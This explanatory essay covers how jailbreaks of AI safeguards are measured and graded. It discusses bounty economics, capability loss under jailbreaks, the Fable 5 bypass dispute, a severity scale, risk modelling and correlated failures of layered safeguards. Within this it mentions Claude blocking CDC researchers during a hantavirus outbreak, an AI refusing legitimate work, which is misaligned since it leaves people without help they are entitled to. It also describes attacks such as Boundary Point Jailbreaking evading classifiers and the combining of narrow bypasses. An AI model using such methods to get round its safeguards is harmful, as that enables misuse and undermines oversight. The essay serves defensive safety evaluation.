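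Anthropic's public challenge paid its winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour participants spent on it. Many people take part for fun or reputation, so prizes don't have to match professional wages. But specialists who could earn ten times as much elsewhere may have stayed away.

A bounty also competes with what the finder could get by selling the jailbreak. Most researchers wouldn't sell to criminals at any price, so developers don't have to outbid criminals for their findings. But someone willing to sell could earn more than the bounty, because the developer pays only once and a seller can sell the same method repeatedly until it stops working. Ten buyers at $5,000 each would pay twice as much as a $25,000 bounty.

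How much a buyer would pay for a bypass depends on the alternatives. A criminal group has little reason to spend $25,000 on hacking help from a hosted model if it can download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. A bypass is worth much more if it provides something no open model can. An organisation as rich as Aum Shinrikyo, which spent tens of millions of dollars on making sarin, could easily outbid a bounty of this size. Developers should therefore offer the largest bounties for bypasses that unlock the capabilities where their models are furthest ahead of open ones.

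### What a high success rate leaves out

Widely publicized tests often report how many attacks worked but not how much effort they took. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows that all three products would sometimes discuss things they were supposed to refuse. But the five-turn figure covers only the successful conversations, and the effort needed to get past a safeguard also includes the failed attempts before them.

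The article's headline also cites success rates of up to 88%. That number apparently comes from Cisco's study in May, where it was the result for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. It covered all the kinds of harm in the study, some far less serious than biological weapons. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the extra filters that companies add to their products, and deliberately included difficult prompts. They warn against treating their rates as measurements of actual harm.

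Even a correct figure of 88% for biology wouldn't measure how dangerous the answers were. A simple success rate could count both an answer that repeats an encyclopaedia's history of anthrax and one that explains why an experiment keeps failing. It also wouldn't show whether the answers were right, or whether the jailbreak had made the model worse at the task.

Success rates also leave out the legitimate users a safeguard blocks. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

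The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under a system like this, a jailbreak that took an expert 300 hours to find could still get a high grade if anyone could then paste it into a chat window.

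## Judging what a successful bypass gives the attacker

A jailbreak can break a developer's rules without giving the attacker anything useful. The model's answer may be wrong, or no better than what the attacker could have got elsewhere.

The value of a bypass is the difference between what the attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what they could do with their best alternative. Suppose an unguarded model completes 80% of the tasks an attacker cares about, and the best open-weight model completes 55%. If a jailbreak reduces the model's ability by a quarter, the jailbroken model completes 60%. The attacker then gains 5 percentage points instead of 25, which is a four-fifths reduction in the benefit. If the best alternative completed only 10%, the attacker would still gain 50 of a possible 70 points. Capability loss therefore removes the largest share of the benefit when attackers already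 have a model nearly as good, which is also when the developer's safeguards have the least benefit to withhold.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

It is hard to measure how much capability a model loses on harmful tasks when it is jailbroken, because only an expert can judge whether bomb instructions are any good, and outsiders rarely have an unguarded copy of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They trained or instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers against known solutions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that its existing safeguards would block them.

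They defined the loss as:

**(accuracy without refusals − accuracy through the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusals**

The second accuracy figure counts only the questions the model answered under the jailbreak, which separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak works.

Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%, while others barely reduced it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and a loss that large would leave it solving about 8%. How often a jailbreak got an answer wasn't clearly related to how good the answers were, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that an attacker would get useful help. In one case, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but gave an answer of 7 kilograms instead of 20, and anyone checking only for refusals would have counted that as a success.

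Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones, which would be reassuring, but newer evidence suggests this no longer holds. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

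Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Even then, it beat a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on every set of questions. The weaker models often failed to work out what the jailbroken prompt was asking, while the stronger ones could understand it and still have enough capacity left to answer.

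The two studies used different models and mostly different attacks, so the older result may still be right for the models it covered. The newer result is the better guide for a developer releasing a leading model today.

Even 7.7% probably overstates the protection against a skilled attacker, who would choose a good jailbreak rather than an average one. The strongest attack in the study, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's ability by about 2%. It also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers didn't make the answers worse. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers, and some that often succeeded reduced the model's ability by about a third. An attacker without the skill or money for the best method might therefore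 get noticeably worse help.

These figures come from one developer's models and from harmless multiple-choice questions. Picking the right answer from a list is much easier than writing a plan that works. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks.

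One possible reason is that small errors compound. If a jailbreak cuts the chance of getting each step right by 2%, and the task has 20 steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing falls by about a third (1 − 0.98^20). Zhu and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation but didn't test it. A model that checks its work could avoid some of this drop.

They nevertheless advise against relying on capability loss in a safety case, the structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The loss shrinks as models improve, and the best attacks already avoid nearly all of it. A developer that wants to include it should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice is more credible because the researchers work at Anthropic, which had used capability loss in its own argument a year earlier.

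### The trial with a jailbroken model

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a small trial that measured how much a jailbreak helped people, rather than how it affected test scores. Anthropic recruited 24 people with backgrounds in science or technology but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

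The participants worked in three groups of eight. One had only internet search tools, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both others. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

For these novices, the safeguard seems to have removed most of the model's uplift even after an expert had bypassed it. A count of successful jailbreaks would not have shown this.

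With only eight people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The gap between the jailbroken and unguarded models is stronger evidence, because it showed up despite the small groups. At first, technical problems also made it hard for the jailbreak group to reach the model and the tool. Anthropic gave them an extra day and confirmed they could get relevant answers, but lost time or frustration might still have lowered their scores.

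The trial covered a single jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would cause the same loss. Its public challenge on chemical weapons questions also suggests a loss, but less strongly. Averaged over the eight questions, answers that passed scored about 31% lower for detail than an unguarded model's. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they could probably have got better ones.

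The trial doesn't contradict the later finding of a 2% loss, because it used an earlier model, a different jailbreak and a long written task. Jailbreaks may reduce performance on such tasks more than on multiple-choice questions. The obvious next experiment would give novices the best current jailbreak on a current model, with enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

### What the Fable 5 bypass released

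The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether a bypass had released anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

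A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

The government was concerned that only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable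 5* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the matter and believed users could remove the safeguards.

Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to reach the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials gave no details in their first call.

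Anthropic gave a very different account of the bypass in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Weaker models later matched Fable 5's results in the company's tests, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code.

Outsiders had little evidence to judge between these accounts. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Amazon's paper was unpublished, and the officials' claim about the five other companies appeared without technical details.

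Anthropic gave the paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She wrote that the prompts that worked were ordinary defensive requests, and that turning the output into scripts that tested the repairs took several manual steps. She concluded that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders.

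Her description supports Anthropic's claim that the demonstrated harm was small, but it doesn't settle what else the technique could have done. Weaker models found the same flaws, so those flaws were easy to find. They therefore can't show whether the bypass released Mythos 5's special abilities. Testing that would require using the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities of this kind, but the comparison it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

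Amazon itself seems to accept that this is the important test. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, it describes the most important aim of such safeguards as keeping adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Finding known or planted flaws is much weaker evidence of the ability to do such research than finding a serious new flaw.

An official could reasonably reply that the government shouldn't have to wait for someone to find a serious new flaw before acting. But if officials worried that Fable 5's safeguards were weak in general, blocking one technique wouldn't have been enough to reassure them. Broader testing may have helped reassure them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

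The new filter also shows how little blocking an answer may change. When it stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it, the user may still get equivalent help. Rerouting makes sense if the request is harmless and the aim is to keep Fable 5's stronger abilities away from attackers, but it would not if the answer Amazon obtained were itself dangerous.

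The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

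The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. The officials' claim about Mythos 5's full abilities would be far more serious if true, but they gave no public evidence for it. They may have had classified evidence or other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### A scale for grading jailbreaks

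After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real consequence, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The grade is the sum of scores on four measures. The table gives rough scores for Amazon's finding, first as Anthropic described it and then as the officials did.

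| Measure | Question | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No gain | Very large gain |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Few | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Moderate, given the manual steps | Unknown |
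| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Easily, since the prompts were ordinary | Easily |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Amazon's finding would get that grade on Anthropic's account, but would probably be near the top of the scale on the officials' account. The scale shows what the two sides disagreed about, but resolving the disagreement would require the missing test on harder flaws.

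The first measure is also why the Log4Shell jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but rates zero today. A grade should therefore list its date and the tools used for comparison. A bypass that unlocked Mythos 5's abilities would give a skilled team much less once a comparable open-weight model was free to download.

The same bypass might still help someone without the computers to run that open model, so a single grade can hide differences between attackers. Anthropic's measure of capability gain gives most weight to help that is useful to experts. A jailbreak that mainly helps novices could therefore get a low score for gain, even if it helps thousands of them. The scores for ease and discoverability only partly make up for this.

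Another problem with adding the scores is that a public jailbreak that helps slightly with many tasks could get the same total as a secret one that helps enormously with a few. Developers would want to block the public one quickly and find out who has the secret one. Developers should publish all four scores along with the grade.

### Who decides the score

Researchers who find a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 can submit it through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews it. Anthropic therefore grades failures of its own product, and it has an incentive to grade leniently because a high grade could lead to an expensive repair, annoyed customers or another government order.

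The draft limits this a little. Reviewers may raise a grade above the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. That rule doesn't help if they underestimate the capability gain and score it zero, because a zero ends the process. Capability gain is also the hardest score for an outsider to check. The finder of a jailbreak can show how many tasks it works on, but may have no access to a model without safeguards and no way of knowing what the safeguards still block.

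Giving the scoring to the government wouldn't automatically fix this, since officials who have just ordered a model's withdrawal have a reason to grade its jailbreak harshly. It would be better for two independent teams with access to the unguarded model to score the finding without knowing each other's answer. They should name the alternative tools they tried and publish any large disagreement. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to important models and their safeguards, which would make part of this possible.

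### Several minor bypasses together

Grading jailbreaks one at a time can also miss the danger of using several. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has five narrow jailbreaks, each of which unlocks help with a different stage. None would score highly for breadth, but together they would be as useful to that attacker as a universal jailbreak, because they cover the whole attack.

Anthropic recognises this problem and lists combinations with other open findings as a possible reason to raise a grade. But reviewers decide whether to raise it, and they first have to notice the connection. That could be hard if different people reported the five jailbreaks over several months, or if reviewers closed some of them as CJS-0.

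A zero for one stage is also less reassuring than a zero for a whole attack, because other models may manage each stage separately but fail to carry out all five in order. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones on short hacking tasks than on long ones. Comparing models on single vulnerabilities could therefore understate how much a jailbroken Fable 5 would contribute to a complete attack. Capability loss would reduce that contribution, because using a jailbreak at every stage gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

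Reviewers can't tell from the separate scores which effect is larger. To find out, they would have to keep a list of every unfixed bypass, including those graded zero, and regularly ask a red team to attempt a complete attack using any of them. The team should also try the same attack with the best freely available model. If the attack succeeds only with the jailbroken model, the grade should reflect the whole attack.

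## Turning the measurements into an estimate of risk

A red team might report that an expert needs seven hours to get past a model's safeguards, and that the jailbroken model is nearly as capable as the unguarded one. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs to know whether seven hours of work would deter most of the people who would misuse it or hardly any. The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could estimate this by combining the red team's results with estimates of how long attackers will keep trying and how often they will succeed.

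### From hours of evasion to expected harm

In the safety case, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of one route to harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to as many of these as they can, in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer), so a jailbreak that makes the model's answers less helpful gets a lower score.

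Each red-teamer's results form an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after a given time. If someone spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, their curve stays flat until then and rises steeply afterward. If they need a new trick for every request, it rises slowly throughout.

Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer lets them keep their accounts, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their time. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves into **E(r)**, the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests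 answered.

The other inputs describe the attackers and what they can do:

- **a** is the number of attempts a year, and **D** is the expected damage from a successful one.
- **f(t)** is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying.
- **p(t)** is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt. It has three versions: p_none with no model, p_pre with the unguarded model and p_post with the safeguarded one.
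- **Q** is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded model.

Experts estimate p_none and p_pre, and the developer works out p_post from the evasion curve:

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

This means an attacker can still get as far as they would with the unguarded model, but it takes longer. For example, an attacker who makes five requests a day might need 100 of them, or 20 days' work, to reach a 2% chance of success with the unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches 2% after 60 days, and many people will have given up by then.

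The risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

**U = R_post − R_none**

(The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, but its definitions show that this should be p_none.)

To continue the example with more invented numbers, suppose ten people make an attempt each year, and five give up after 20 days and the other five after 60. Each day of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success with the unguarded model and 0.02 points with no model. The safeguards make everything take three times as long, so a day with the safeguarded model adds only about 0.033 points. We would then expect 0.40 successes a year with the unguarded model, 0.13 with the safeguarded one and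 0.08 with no model. The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.32 successes a year to 0.05, or by about five-sixths.

Taken literally, the formula can make a safeguarded model look safer than no model. If the safeguards made the work take ten times as long, each day would add only 0.01 points, which is less than the attacker could add without AI. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the developer shouldn't let p_post fall below p_none.

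Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. They admit that some of their assumptions are false and call the uplift calculation a "toy model", but they argue that a developer can choose inputs that err towards overstating the risk.

The calculation covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The method also suits slow harms better than fast ones. Using example inputs, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly, and the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. A developer that fixed such problems within a month would be in time, unless the jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days.

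### An example with three kinds of attacker

A developer worried about several kinds of attacker can simplify this calculation by using one number for each group, the share that the safeguard stops. All the inputs below are invented. Anyone the safeguard stops has the same chance of success as they would without the model.

| | Casual users | Persistent novices | Skilled teams |
|---|---|---|---|
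| Attackers per year | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of causing harm with the model's help | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance without it | 0 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| Share the safeguard stops | 99% | 50% | 5% |

Multiplying the number of attackers by their chance of success gives the expected number of harmful events per year:

| | Casual users | Persistent novices | Skilled teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
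| No model | 0 | 100 × 0.02% = 0.02 | 5 × 1.8% = 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Unguarded model | 10,000 × 0.0001% = 0.01 | 100 × 0.1% = 0.10 | 5 × 2% = 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Model with safeguard | 100 × 0.0001% = 0.0001 | 50 × 0.1% + 50 × 0.02% = 0.06 | 4.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 1.8% = 0.0995 | 0.160 |
| Safeguard after a jailbreak spreads among novices | 0.0001 | 95 × 0.1% + 5 × 0.02% = 0.096 | 0.0995 | 0.196 |

The safeguard blocks 98.5% of attackers. The unguarded model adds 0.10 events a year, and the safeguard prevents about half of that increase. Total harm falls by only 24%, because 0.11 events a year would happen even if the model didn't exist. Novices make up 1% of the attackers but account for about four-fifths of the benefit.

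The last row shows what happens if somebody shares an easy jailbreak and the safeguard then stops only 5% of novices. Just 45 more people get through, so the share of attackers blocked falls only from 98.5% to 98.0%. But the safeguard now removes only 14% of the harm the model adds, down from about 50%. A developer that tracked only its block rate could easily miss the change.

The added risk depends heavily on how quickly the developer blocks the jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked all year, the model would add 0.086 events despite the safeguard. If the developer blocked it after a month, and attempts were spread evenly over the year, the model would add 0.053 events, close to the original 0.050.

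### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

Red teams can measure how hard a safeguard is to beat, and controlled trials can measure how much a model helps people with particular tasks. Analysts mostly have to guess how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist, and how often people who do well in a trial would succeed in a real attack.

The effect of safeguards can be one of the least supported inputs to a risk estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying attempts, chance of success and damage, then subtracting the harm without AI. Their best-supported input is the total cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They have the least evidence for how much safeguards and restricted access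 reduce the harm. They chose those values themselves, along with the chances of success and the number of attacks.

Using their central guesses, Anterola and colleagues estimate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any company meets it. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

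*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of epidemics started by up to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them. It combines estimates of how many people have different levels of training, what share of each group could make a virus, how many would try and how often an attack would start an epidemic. The result is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. Assuming no safeguards, this would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan the attack. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the first figure and 0.15% to 13% for the second.

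Righetti had the best evidence on how many people have the relevant training and how deadly epidemics are, and the worst on how many people would try and whether their virus would spread. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave similar medians, but they had seen Righetti's reasoning first, which may have biased their answers towards it.

Experts can also be badly wrong about things that researchers later measure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists predicted 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 16%. A developer that used the virologists' figure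 in a risk calculation would have overstated the novices' success rate nearly eightfold.

The same caution applies to forecasts of how well safeguards work. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With countermeasures, it fell to 0.4%, a cut of almost 90% in the added risk. But the countermeasures included keeping the weights of leading models closed and making DNA suppliers screen their orders, as well as defences against jailbreaks, so we can't tell how much the experts thought safeguards would achieve alone.

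### Testing how much the guesses matter

A developer can find out which guesses matter most with a sensitivity test. It changes one input at a time, across the range it considers plausible, and sees how far the answer moves. This table does that for the example with three kinds of attacker, before the jailbreak spreads:

| Input | Values tried | Share of added harm removed | Added events a year that remain |
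|---|---|---|---|
| Share of casual users stopped | 90% to 99.9% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 0.051 to 0.050 |
| Share of novices stopped | 20% to 80% | 26% to 74% | 0.074 to 0.026 |
| Novices' chance of success with help | 0.05% to 0.2% | 51% to 50% | 0.025 to 0.100 |
| Number of skilled teams | 1 to 25 | 54% to 37% | 0.042 to 0.088 |

Improving the safeguard against casual users raises the share of all attackers blocked from about 90% to 99% but hardly reduces the harm. Finding out how many novices the safeguard stops would be much more useful to the developer.

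Raising the novices' chance of success barely changes the percentage of added harm removed, but it quadruples the harm that remains. Developers should report the remaining harm as well as the percentage reduction, because the percentage alone leaves out one of the biggest uncertainties.

Changing one input at a time can also understate the danger. If the safeguard stops only 20% of novices, the remaining harm rises by 0.024 events a year. If instead their chance of success with help is 0.2%, it rises by 0.050. If both are true, it rises by 0.104, more than the two increases combined, because the extra novices who get through are also more likely to succeed.

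Righetti found a similar effect. Raising only the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would try, to one in a million, left them below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. In reality the two could easily rise together, since more people may try something once it becomes easier.

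*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to vary all the inputs at once. Experts give a range for each input. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from every range and recalculates the risk, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. The spread will be too narrow if the experts are overconfident, or if the computer draws inputs separately when they rise and fall together.

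Developers should also test their assumptions about who benefits from the AI model. In the invented example, novices account for 80% of the harm the AI model adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models of cyberattacks, seven of which indicate that AI raises the risk. Across these risk models, AI does not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. A cyber estimate that assumes novices gain the most could therefore be wrong.

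### Why layers don't multiply

The share of attackers a safeguard stops often depends on several layers. Multiplying the layers' separately measured failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the standard example, in which two protections each fail 10% of the time and both fail only 1% of the time. If both layers miss the same requests, the combined failure rate stays at 10%.

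Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

**Chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to p₁ × p₂.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared actual and predicted miss rates for combinations of systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, nearly five times as often, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. An AI judge paired with a simple filter that looks for patterns in the text missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying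 their individual miss rates. A simpler layer can therefore be a better addition than a second sophisticated one if it makes different mistakes.

No attacker in Yang's test tried to beat both layers, so real results could be worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers around two older open-weight models, using attacks that adapted to the defences. On the main model, a single classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other layers made no clear difference. A different attack got past that classifier 19% of the time. Wherever the test could detect a difference, combining the results for single layers understated how many attacks got through the complete system. It also understated refusals of harmless requests, predicting 60% when the system actually refused 83%.

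Layers can fail together because some requests are easier to get answered, which explained much of the correlation in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. They can also fail together because they share an origin. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Other researchers repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. A developer that trains its model and its classifier on the same data should expect them to fail on some of the same requests.

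*SAGE* (2026) proves that shared causes of failure limit how much extra layers can help. If there is a 2% chance that something disables every layer at once, a developer can't justify claiming a failure rate below 2%, however many layers it adds. To justify a lower rate, it has to make the shared failure less likely, for example by using layers from different suppliers.

Whether the same people beat both safeguards can change a risk estimate a lot. Suppose that in the invented example classifiers and identity checks would each stop half of the novices on their own. If the two work independently, a quarter of the novices get through both, and the safeguards remove 70% of the added harm. But people who are good at beating classifiers may also be good at getting new accounts. If exactly the same people beat both, half of the novices get through and the reduction is 50%. The developer can find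 out how much the two groups overlap only by making the same testers face both layers.

### Are the numbers worth having?

One objection to such calculations is that they make guesses look precise. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the US government's elaborate 2006 assessment for mathematical mistakes and for "models with fidelity far exceeding existing data". It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. Any calculation that assumes a fixed number of attackers has a similar problem with behaviour, since people may change their plans when a safeguard appears or a jailbreak leaks.

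Risk estimates are hard to check when catastrophes are rare. In the invented example, if attacks happen independently, the chance of a year without any harmful event is 85% with the safeguard and 81% without it, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a quiet year. Averages can also mislead. Righetti's estimate of the risk without AI help amounts to about 2,000 expected deaths a year, but nearly every year would have none, and a very bad one might have millions.

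Developers also have an incentive to choose reassuring inputs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants. It suggests using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that no single person controls the result.

These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable when they release a model. That decision implies a rough estimate of the remaining risk, even if nobody has written it down. If the estimate is written down, outsiders can challenge it, for example by arguing that 100 novices is too few or that the safeguard would never stop half of them.

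A developer can also start with the level of risk it will accept and calculate how many attackers the safeguard must stop. Suppose it decides in advance that the model in the example may add no more than 0.06 harmful events a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the safeguard must stop at least 37% of novices. The developer then only needs to know whether the true share is safely above 37%, and a red team has a much better chance of establishing that than of telling whether the share is 50% or 55%. Since the other inputs are still uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation with more pessimistic ones. If the required share rises to 80%, it shouldn't rely on a safeguard that stops half.

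## Checking for an effect on real offenders

Any estimate of misuse risk includes guesses about what attackers will do, so a developer should compare it with what attackers have done. If a safeguard works, it should have effects outside the laboratory, and these should differ between kinds of attacker. A casual user who gives up after a refusal leaves no crime to record. A state-backed group that loses its accounts will probably carry on with other tools, perhaps more slowly.

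| Attacker | What we might see if the safeguard works | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Police find fewer useful answers from the model on attackers' devices | Attackers use another model or delete their chats |
| Persistent novice | Banned users return less often, and criminals charge more for working accounts | Returning users hide better, or more people want accounts |
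| Skilled small team | Operations take longer, and less of the work runs on the model | The team prefers an open-weight model |
| State-backed group | The developer discovers operations earlier, though their number hardly changes | Investigators have improved for other reasons |

Hardly anyone collects this information systematically. Most public evidence consists of individual cases, which can show how a safeguard failed but rarely how many people it stopped.

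### Lone attackers

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a US Army Green Beret named Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven people. According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he acted alone and used ChatGPT while planning the attack.

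The safeguards probably did very little. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 of them in under eight minutes. The local sheriff doubted the questions could have raised any flags before the explosion.

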